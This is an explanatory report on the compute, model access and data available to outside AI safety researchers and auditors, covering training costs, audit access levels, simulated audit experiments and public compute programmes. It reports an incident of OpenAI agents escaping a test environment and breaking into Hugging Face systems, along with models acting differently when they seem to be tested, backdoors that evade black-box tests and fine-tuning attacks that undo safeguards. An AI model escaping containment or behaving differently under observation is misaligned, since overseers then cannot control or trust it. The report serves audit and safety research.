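Four H100s would need more than four years for the 70-billion-parameter run, and they don't have enough memory to do it without elaborate workarounds. A common training method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store each parameter along with its latest adjustment and a running record of earlier ones. The 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 gigabytes, which fits on two 80-gigabyte H100s with some room for the data. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill 14 H100s.

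A group with the money may still struggle to find the chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that short-term rentals had sold out in early 2026. When the firm, which also helps to arrange rentals, looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Most large neoclouds preferred contracts of at least a year. The price of such a contract rose from $1.70 per H100-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the March price, a group that needed 128 H100s for a five-day experiment would have to spend $2.6 million to rent them for a year.

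One training run is rarely enough, either. O'Brien and colleagues needed one model trained on unfiltered data for comparison and another for each version of the filter. Their contract for all the pre-training runs was $476,000, which would pay for about ten full runs at $2.95 an hour. To afford more filtering experiments, they stopped training each model well before it could compete with the best models of its size. Their models can still be compared fairly with each other, but they are weaker than the models people use.

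### Fine-tuning a model to give it a fault

The same formula applies to fine-tuning, which uses far fewer tokens. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, to see how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge. The formula gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations for the largest attack, which would take less than nine hours on one H100 and cost about $25. Small jobs use chips less efficiently, so the real cost may have been a few times higher. Training the model originally took about 1,800 times as many tokens as the largest attack.

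Researchers also fine-tune models to create a fault they want to study. In emergent misalignment, a model that learns to give bad answers on one narrow subject starts to give them on unrelated subjects too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* compares three such models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport. Between 27 and 35% of their answers on other subjects were misaligned.

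They also used a test that requires no new answers. They took pairs of existing answers to the same question, one misaligned and one not, and measured how fine-tuning had changed the probability the model gave to each. In a set of ten pairs kept for checking, all three models had moved towards the misaligned answer in nine. The medical model had written the answers, which weakens this evidence. The test takes very little computation, but the researcher needs to see the model's probabilities, which a public interface may not show.

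Experiments like these can take very little compute. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, for example, takes about 18 minutes on one H100. But these experiments only show that a model can have the fault and what it looks like. Finding out whether a company's usual training would produce the same fault may take a full training run.

### Looking inside a model

To study a model's internals, researchers record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. A sparse autoencoder is more ambitious. It is a separate network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, in the hope that each pattern corresponds to something a person can recognise. Its training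 minimises

reconstruction error + λ × number of patterns in use

where λ sets how strongly the training favours using few patterns.

The runs for a small study of this kind can take only minutes. *SplInterp* (2025) compares two ways of training sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight Google model with about two billion parameters. It used at most 10,000 sets of activations, and the runs took three to seven minutes.

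Covering a whole model takes far more compute, because a sparse autoencoder usually describes only one place in one layer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the high cost of a comprehensive set limited what researchers outside industry could do. Google DeepMind, where they work, trained and publicly released a set covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the compute at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, which has nine billion parameters and was trained on eight trillion tokens. By the formula, that is about 6.5 × 10²² operations, or 45,000 H100-hours. Renting the chips would cost about $130,000, three times as much as training the 7-billion-parameter model in the example.

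Other researchers can now use these tools without paying for them. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proposes a new training method and compares it with Google's tools on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The new method used at most 500 million training tokens, while Google's had used 4 to 16 billion. A small group would have had trouble training the comparison tools itself.

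The newest tools are again difficult for outsiders to make. To follow how a model reaches an answer over several steps, researchers need tools that span many layers. In a straightforward design, doubling the number of layers quadruples the computation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) reduced this to roughly proportional growth, but they trained cross-layer transcoders, which cover every layer at once, for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models. The larger of those has 1 billion parameters, while the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion. Storage is another obstacle. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, enough to fill 5,500 disks of 20 terabytes each.

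### Experiments at the frontier

Testing a new training method on a frontier model requires a frontier training run. On the same assumptions as before, the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4 would take about 350 million H100-hours. A proper test of data filtering at that scale would need two runs, one with the filter and one without, and even a frontier lab would hesitate to spend so much on a comparison.

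| Experiment | Chip rental at $2.95 per H100-hour | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens | $25 | 2 hours |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens | $43,000 | 5 months |
| Train Google's 2024 set of tools for Gemma 2 | $130,000 | 15 months |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens | $430,000 | 4 years, if it fitted |
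| Train Grok 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 years |

However, most research on frontier models doesn't require training one. A lab's staff can question a finished model, fine-tune it or inspect its activations with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The main obstacle for outsiders who want to do the same is usually getting the lab's permission.

### Whether important research has to be expensive

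The argument about compute depends only on some important safety research requiring a lot of it, and some clearly does. For example, data filtering is a promising way to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models, and O'Brien and colleagues couldn't have run their tests of it with only four GPUs. But if most important safety research needs little compute, outsiders can still do most of it.

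Checking a safeguard often takes much less compute than building one. Before data filtering, developers tried to protect open-weight models with further training after pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues cite a series of studies in which researchers undid such protections with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, an important finding that must have taken very little compute. In their own study, models trained on filtered data held up much better, for as many as 10,000 steps, but failed a test that needed little compute. The models could use the missing information when researchers put it in the prompt, and an attack that combined fine-tuning with such prompts got past every defence in the study.

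This is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants outsiders to check companies' claims. A company may spend millions of dollars on a safeguard that an outsider with access to the model can break for $25. The outsider's cost advantage is smaller for long agent evaluations, which are expensive to run, and it disappears when a claim is about training. If a company says its new training method made a model more honest, an outsider can measure how honest the model is now, but not how honest it would have been without the method.

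Expensive experiments can also serve many researchers if someone publishes the results in a usable form. O'Brien and colleagues released their models, many with copies saved partway through training. A student can now study what filtering does to a model's internals without spending $46,000 on a training run. But she can't use these models to learn the effect of filtering out text about hacking instead, because the team didn't train a model that way.

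### Open-weight models as a substitute

The developer of an open-weight model has already paid to train it, which is the most expensive step. Researchers can download the model, fine-tune it and work on its internals in ways that companies seldom permit with their closed models.

The largest open-weight models, some with about a trillion parameters, are still hard to run. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters alone would fill the memory of 13 H100s, three times as many chips as the typical academic in Khandelwal's survey could use. Ordinary fine-tuning, at 16 bytes per parameter, would need 200 H100s. By the formula, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would take only about 42 chip-hours, which would cost $120, and 200 chips would finish in under a quarter of an hour. The difficulty is getting 200 connected chips at once. Researchers can rent them when they are available, or use methods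 that train only a small number of additional parameters and need much less memory. Even so, many groups that could easily afford the chip-hours can't work on models of this size.

Open models also trail the best closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues put the lag at six to twelve months, based on studies from 2024, which is within the Singapore agenda's range. The delay matters little for research into how language models work in general, but it matters more for research into dangerous abilities, because outsiders can't examine the internals of a model with a new ability until months after companies have deployed one. The lag may grow. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that US limits on advanced computing could delay the next models from Z.AI and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers of leading open-weight models.

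An open model that matched the best closed one would still have different training data and different faults. Outsiders could use it to learn what can go wrong in a model of that ability and to develop tests, but not to check what a company says about its own product.

### Whether findings from small models carry over

There is some evidence that findings from small models hold for large ones, but most of it concerns research methods. McDougall and colleagues trained the same basic tools on five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 100 times as many parameters as the smallest. At every size, most of the patterns the tools found were rarely active, which is what the method is designed to produce. Anthropic had earlier reported that, in its own models, cross-layer transcoders explain a model's answer with fewer parts than single-layer tools do. McDougall and colleagues generally found the same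 in a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters.

So a researcher can develop a method on a small model with a reasonable hope, though no guarantee, that it will work on a larger one. For one method of tracing a model's reasoning, McDougall and colleagues still list extending it to larger models as an open problem. O'Brien and colleagues had similar trouble adapting an Anthropic technique that trains a model on invented documents. They wrote documents containing false biology, hoping to make the model less useful to an attacker, and reported negative results.

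There is less reason to expect dangerous behaviour to carry over, because some of it depends on ability. An agent has to be fairly good at using the web before it can cheat by finding a benchmark's answers there, so a weaker agent could look more honest because it is less capable. Models can also react differently to the same instruction. In Kapoor's study, agents were told not to guess on one benchmark, and some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then withheld correct answers they had found because they weren't sure of them. Someone who had tested only other models might have missed this.

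Researchers also can't fully study in small models how much AI could help someone make biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it adopted stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Nobody would expect that of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*, so O'Brien and colleagues tested them on harmless knowledge related to the dangerous kind, and found that filtering made them do worse. A frontier model knows far more science and might be able to work out part of what the filter removed. It would probably also make better use of dangerous information that someone put into its prompt. The study is a good reason to try filtering on larger models, though it may not protect them as well.

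Researchers can learn more by repeating an experiment at several sizes. Training models with 0.7, 2.1 and 7 billion parameters on the same 500 billion tokens would cost about $60,000, and training each one both with and without a filter would cost $120,000. If the filter worked as well on the largest model as on the smallest, researchers would have a reason to expect it to work at 70 billion parameters too. If it worked less well as the models got larger, a developer would know to be careful about relying on it. These experiments give little warning of abilities that none of the small models has, and researchers need a model that has such an ability to study it.

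## Model access, data and compute in outside audits

The models with the newest abilities are usually closed, so an outsider who wants to audit one (test it systematically, or check its developer's claims about it) needs access from the developer as well as chips. The developer decides how much of the model the auditor can see, which documents they can read, how many questions they can ask the model and how long they have.

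In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from the non-profit evaluator METR, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they had six days and could not query the main model involved. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they also had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people. More computing power could have let them run more agents, but it would not have given them access to the model or more time.

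### From black-box to white-box access

The usual names for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. White-box access is full access, including the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how a small change in each number would change the output) and permission to fine-tune the model.

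An evaluator with full white-box access could also copy the weights. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator sends programs to the developer's servers and gets back results, while the weights stay there.

Researchers don't always define grey-box and white-box access the same way. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list it only under white-box. A statement that an evaluator had grey-box access therefore means little without a list of what the evaluator could do.

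Outside-the-box access, as Casper and colleagues call it, covers information about how the developer built and tested the model, including training data, source code, documents and the results of the company's own tests. This information can save an evaluator weeks or months of searching for good fine-tuning settings, which the developer already has. Training data can also reveal problems directly. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked and that would have been hard to find by questioning a finished model.

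How many queries an evaluator needs depends on what each one reveals. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only the outputs would need about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of getting that answer at least once, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the developer also shows token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the answer's probability from a single pass through the model by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This only works for an answer that the evaluator can write down in advance. Credits for using a model pay for more queries but don't add information, such as token probabilities, to each one.

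### The case against relying on black-box access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators get black-box access. Casper and colleagues argue that this is too little for a rigorous audit, because questioning a model can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. If 3,000 randomly chosen questions of one kind produce no failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 such questions, but can conclude nothing about other kinds. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, could pass millions of ordinary tests. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the fault.

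Auditors with black-box access also can't tell which part of a system produced a result. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. If only the filter blocked it, anyone who bypasses the filter can get dangerous answers from the model.

White-box access greatly reduces the computation needed to find inputs that cause failures. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. To learn how each number affects an image classifier, a black-box evaluator could change them one at a time, which takes about 150,000 queries for one step of the search. An evaluator with white-box access can compute the gradient, which gives all 150,000 effects at once and takes roughly as much computation as a few queries. Some black-box methods need fewer queries, but Casper and colleagues describe many of them as inefficient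 versions of white-box methods. Gradients are harder to use on language models because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, though researchers have found ways around this.

Casper and colleagues also describe how internal access could reassure an evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the evaluator can compare the chatbot's answers to self-described liberals with its answers to self-described conservatives, but can't test every conversation. With white-box access, they can train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

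Black-box tests have the advantages that they work on models of any design and carry fewer risks for the developer, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Their claim that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice now looks too strong, because some models, such as Claude 4.6, often mention that they seem to be in a test and may therefore behave differently. Still, Cen and Alur call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leave open when auditors need more, so their position is close to that of Casper and colleagues.

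An outside evaluator with chips can get some of the benefits of white-box access without the developer's help. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on open-weight models, then tried them on the closed ones. But if such an attack fails, the evaluator doesn't know whether the closed model is safe or just different from the open one.

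Few studies directly compare query-only access with deeper access to a model. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which researchers looked for an objective hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while a team limited to queries did not. They also cite a study in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than black-box ones.

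### Why developers refuse more access

Developers worry that an evaluator, or someone who hacks an evaluator, could steal the model or learn how it works. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and activations can reveal more. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers a, by a table of weights W. An evaluator who could see both a and the product Wa for 8,192 sufficiently different inputs could solve for every weight in a layer that takes 8,192 numbers. Casper and colleagues therefore think a rule against sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a model. Sharing a small sample of weights would do little harm, but sharing certain intermediate results could let someone reconstruct the weights.

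Privacy is another concern, because training data can contain personal information. Some access could also help criminals. Evaluators often want a version of the model without its safety training, which one of them could use to help carry out a cyberattack. A list of weaknesses in the company's filters would also help attackers. Charnock and colleagues add that supervising evaluators takes staff time and can delay a release.

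Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to people familiar with the talks in autumn 2026. Proposed remedies included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another source said the information labs most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

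Casper and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators could work in secure rooms at the company under confidentiality agreements, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. A company's own employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from each other. This comparison reasonably answers the worry about what evaluators remember, but remote access is harder to secure. Casper and colleagues say that designing an interface secure and flexible enough for audits is an open research problem.

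### Three levels of access

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't say exactly what counts as appropriate. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make this concrete, each including everything in the one before it.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
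|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without safety training or filters | Token probabilities, control over how the model picks words, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator chooses |
| Information | Topics in the training data, instructions given to the model, how well its safeguards work | Methods behind the company's own tests, settings for tools | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports |
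| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues suggest the lowest level for minor updates and the highest for models with a large jump in abilities, where the decision to release depends on the results. They think companies could already provide the middle level without much risk. Outside evaluators have often had less than even the lowest level of access. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had one week. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

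Outside assessors' access to models, data and computing power may be changing. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that assessors get unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, will analyse those of OpenAI's models. Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI will supply the computing power for Apollo's tests. Limits on access differ between assessors, and Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons.

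It is less clear whether more of one resource can make up for less of another. Charnock and colleagues think token probabilities could partly compensate for a short evaluation by making results less noisy. But they write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", because a backdoor may be very hard to find without white-box access, even for someone who has read all the training data. They give examples for both claims but no measurements.

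### How Goyal, Cen and Ho measured the trade-offs

Goyal and colleagues measured how access, data and compute interact in three simulated audits. A small neural network, called a probe, stands in for the auditor. It receives what an auditor with a given level of access would see, such as a model's answers or activations, and gives a verdict. The researchers know the right verdicts, so they can train the probe on some examples and score it on others.

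They then repeat this for every combination of the three resources. Access ranges from the output alone, to probabilities or raw scores, to the hidden layers, starting with the layer closest to the output. Data is the number of queries, and compute is the number of parameters in the probe. For each combination r, P(r) is the best score that any of the probe designs reached. Another method might do better with the same resources, so P(r) is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

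On a chart with queries on one axis and access on the other, a level curve joins all the combinations with the same P(r), as a contour line joins points of equal height. If the curve slopes, an auditor with less access can do equally well by making more queries. If it runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't change P(r).

### Estimating unfairness

In the simplest audit, a probe estimates the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some for treating the groups differently and penalising others for it. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries per estimate.

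With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. More access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

This is expected, because unfairness in this sense is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If an auditor tests the model on 50 people from each group, the estimated difference has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. With 5,000 people from each group, the standard error is at most 1 point. The same should hold for other measures of how often a model does something visible, such as refusing harmless requests.

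The benefit of larger probes may partly reflect the experiment's design, because the smallest probes could barely work. With 100 queries, each probe took 5,450 numbers as input, and at the three smallest sizes its layers were only one or two neurons wide.

### Detecting manipulated answers

In the second experiment, the developer sometimes cheated by running the model on an input other than the auditor's query and passing off the response as the answer. Goyal and colleagues made this hard to spot by choosing an input similar to the query, on which the model was about equally confident but gave the opposite prediction.

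The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen manipulated answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With only the model's predictions as input, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries and parameters it had. On average, adding the model's raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, and adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer closest to the input added another 0.05, probably because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and making the probe larger rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes.

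How much access the auditor needs depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version, Goyal and colleagues used the nearest input with the opposite prediction. The model's predictions on those inputs usually had low confidence, so an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the raw score alone. In the main experiment, the cheating developer used real activations from the wrong input, and a more determined one might be harder to catch. Goyal and colleagues expect that forging several layers consistently would be difficult, but they didn't test it.

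### Detecting lies

The third audit used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers instructed each model either to be truthful or to deceive, then asked it whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. They kept only statements that the model got right under neutral conditions, so that a wrong answer would be a lie rather than a mistake. They trained the probe on 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts and never gave it the instruction.

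Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Using thirty times as many transcripts raised AUROC by about 0.17 without hidden layers, but only about 0.06 with them. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

The scores for individual models, averaged over 64 runs with the largest probe, show how far data could replace access:

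| Model | 100 transcripts, no hidden layers | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

For Gemma, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers did about as well as one with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer (0.932 and 0.930). Access to one layer was therefore worth about a 30-fold increase in data. For Mistral, about 1,000 transcripts were enough to make up for the missing layer, but for Qwen, even 3,000 were far from enough. A regulator who used one model to estimate how much data can replace access could therefore be badly wrong about another.

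The high scores are also weaker evidence about lying in general than they seem. Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knows something dangerous. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing when the models chose wrong answers to questions from users with harmful aims. Using more transcripts often made the results on new lies worse.

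One likely reason is that the models were given the instruction to deceive, even though the probe wasn't. The models' activations may contain traces of that instruction, and the probe may have learned to detect it as well as the lie. If so, the experiment overstates how much internal access would help to catch a model that lies without being told to.

### What "compute" means in these results

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can sometimes replace one another. Their experiments used too little compute to show that an evaluator with enough GPUs doesn't need access. Their largest probe had 200,000 parameters, and the largest in the lie-detection audit had 30,000. Training one of the lie-detection probes at one level of access took less than half a minute on a single GPU, on average. Nobody in the study had thousands of GPUs or did the kind of work an evaluator would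 use them for, such as long agent tests or large-scale searches for attacks.

The number of queries is a better guide to how much more computing power could help auditors, because every query uses some. The unfairness results suggest that an evaluator who can pay for many more queries can answer some questions well without seeing inside the model. But queries also need the developer's permission, and someone has to label the answers. When the answers were manipulated, no number of queries helped an auditor who saw only predictions.

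Using internal access took very little computing power. Goyal and colleagues ran about 21,000 transcripts through four language models to record their activations. This took 2.4 GPU-hours, or about $7 at the H100 price of $2.95 an hour. A university group could easily afford the same analysis of a closed model if the developer allowed it.

### Chips without a model, and a model without chips

An evaluator with 1,000 H100s can do useful work on a closed model even with access only through its public interface. They can develop attacks on open-weight models and try them on the closed one, or use their own AI agents to search its answers for problems. They could also train a copy that imitates the closed model's answers. But the copy's activations would show how the copy works, and the original might produce the same answers differently.

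Other evaluators have the weights but can't run them. The two largest models in the lie-detection audit needed two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and one set of transcripts for Llama needed three. Many university groups could manage that. But a trillion-parameter model needs 13 or more H100s, and a group without them could only download the weights and inspect them as files, not run the model.

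The shortage of compute is much easier to fix. Recording Llama's activations on its 5,400 or so main transcripts took 1.2 GPU-hours. If the time grows in proportion to parameter count, a trillion-parameter model would need about 17 GPU-hours, or roughly an hour on two machines with eight H100s each, for $50. A group in this position could do a lot with a few days on a large cluster.

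## Public and donated compute for outside researchers

A researcher who needs more chips has four main places to look: a publicly owned supercomputer, a public scheme that pays for a commercial cloud, a company's gift, or a charity. The terms vary a great deal, and few programmes set anything aside for safety research. These are the terms of some of the main ones in 2026:

| Programme | Who decides | What it gives | Time limit | Reserved for safety |
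|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Expert reviewers, then a committee that includes the suppliers | Depends on the request | 12 months | None |
| UK open access call | Other applicants, a partial lottery and officials | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project | 6 or 12 months | None |
| UK cloud pilot | Officials, with a ballot if too many apply | Up to £400,000 in cloud credits per project | Not stated | None |
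| Nvidia's gift to UK research | Not yet announced | $50 million a year for all projects together | 5 years | All of it |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes | The company | Credits or user accounts | Up to a year, or not stated | One Anthropic programme |

### The US National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR combines time on computers at universities and national laboratories with cloud time and model access that companies contribute. NSF says over 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners have taken part since the launch.

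*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply. A researcher writes a proposal of less than three pages, including a calculation of how much computing the project needs. At least two experts review it. A committee with a member from every supplier then matches the selected projects to machines, and may grant less computing than the researcher requested. Applicants hear back within three months, and getting an account takes another one to three weeks.

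The suppliers include OpenAI and Anthropic, so a representative of either company could end up considering a proposal to look for faults in that company's models. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can have their proposals hidden from the private partners, but then they can't get free access to the company's model through NAIRR.

The government-funded machines on Dahan and colleagues' list have 1,360 H100s or similar chips, enough for about 11.9 million chip-hours a year. The NAIRR pilot has supported around 360 teams and educators a year. An equal split would give each about 33,000 chip-hours, enough to train two 7-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. The real average could be well below that because the machines also serve other programmes, though NAIRR also has some 900 older A100s. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1,300 times as much computing power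 as the 1,360 chips provide.

NAIRR's first call for proposals, open until 1 March 2024, gave priority to projects on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" but considered others too. Dillon (2024) reported that the research goals included testing and evaluation. Under the NAIRR Pilot rules for that call, reviewers judged how well each proposal fitted the theme, and projects were supposed to finish within six months. The US Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* announced the results.

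In May 2024 the pilot opened a broader call. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, from the computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, lists 13 focus areas for that call, one of which combines safety with reliability, security and privacy. By January 2026 there were six areas, and the closest to safety covered "interpretability, security and trust" along with AI for scientific discovery. Safety researchers can still get computing time, but they no longer have priority over researchers working on cancer detection or materials design.

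In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The centre will run a single national portal, support users and coordinate suppliers (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The award covers operations and coordination but not research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's summary of the funding call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so it won't buy any chips.

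A second NSF programme, announced in August 2026, has $100 million for up to ten regional AI hubs. It also relies on others for most of the hardware. NSF will pay for coordination, training and teaching materials, while states, universities, charities and companies pool their resources to provide the computing.

The supply of chips is less secure than the number of programmes suggests. In January 2026 Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", which left Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park as the cloud suppliers. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish NAIRR in law, but the pilot still had no permanent status. NSF's award for ACCESS, an older programme that allocates some of the same machines, ends in 2027, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing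 Research?*.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

Britain has put more of its money into machines. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes the first two supercomputers in its AI Research Resource (AIRR). Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor. Dawn, at Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. Isambard-AI alone has four times as many H100-class chips as the NAIRR machines.

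In January 2025 the government promised to increase AIRR's capacity at least 20-fold by 2030. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) mentions a third machine, Zenith, at Cambridge, and seeks a site for the science department's next supercomputer. That supercomputer will cost £750 million, and its first part should start work in early 2028. Another organisation will run the site, but the department will control who can use the machine.

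Academics get AIRR time for free, but no money for staff. The entry route gives a project up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, now on Isambard-AI and Zenith, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. Spread evenly, the full award would keep about five GPUs running all the time, hardly more than the four that a typical academic in Khandelwal's survey could use. But a group could also use it to run 100 GPUs for four days, which most academics can't do on their own equipment. Through a separate UKRI route, small companies can get 20,000 GPU-hours to develop products before sale.

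Much larger awards were available in the summer of 2026. UKRI's *AI open access call* offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about 17% of the machine's annual capacity. The smallest award, 50,000 hours, would run 200 chips for ten days. Ordinary fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model takes about that many connected chips, so even this award could overcome one of the main obstacles to working on the largest open-weight models. The largest award, 1.4 million hours, would be enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens nine times, but the budget would cover only five awards of that size.

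UKRI uses an unusual selection method in which every applicant must review up to five other proposals. It automatically rejects anyone who doesn't. UKRI divides reviewers into pools so that they can't improve their own chances by marking down a rival. It then sorts the proposals into three tiers and uses a partial lottery to choose among the good ones when there isn't enough time on the machine for all of them. UKRI and the science department make the final decision.

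The rules suit established groups best. Academic project leads have to be lecturers or the equivalent, so a PhD student would need a senior colleague to apply. Applicants also have to show that they have used GPUs before and can't make progress without more. Safety is not one of the six priority areas, which include fusion energy and medical research. A safety project might fit under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms and software tools, but the applicants would have to present it that way. Officials can pause a project's access for urgent national needs.

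The UK government's *Cloud access call* was AIRR's first use of commercial clouds. It was open for one week in July 2026 and aimed to support about 20 projects. Only small and medium-sized businesses could apply, which excluded universities. If 20 projects each got the full £400,000, the total would be £8 million. A cloud programme can start much faster than a new supercomputer. Officials expected the winners to begin in August, while the £750 million machine is still more than a year away. But the government can stop paying for credits just as fast, and it doesn't own any chips afterwards.

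Comparing winners and losers in UKRI's partial lottery could help show whether a shortage of compute changes what researchers study. Applicants to the cloud pilot, whether successful or not, are already expected to take part in surveys and interviews, though they can withdraw. But the pilot would hold a ballot only if far too many firms applied, and companies may respond to extra compute differently from academics.

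### Europe and California

The European Union buys supercomputers jointly with its member states through a body called EuroHPC. The largest is JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, which opened in September 2025. It has about 24,000 GH200s, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, and EuroHPC and Germany each allocate part of its time. In its main 2025 calls for applications, EuroHPC sorted applicants by the size of their request and by whether they were scientists or companies, so safety researchers competed with climate modellers and physicists for the same hours.

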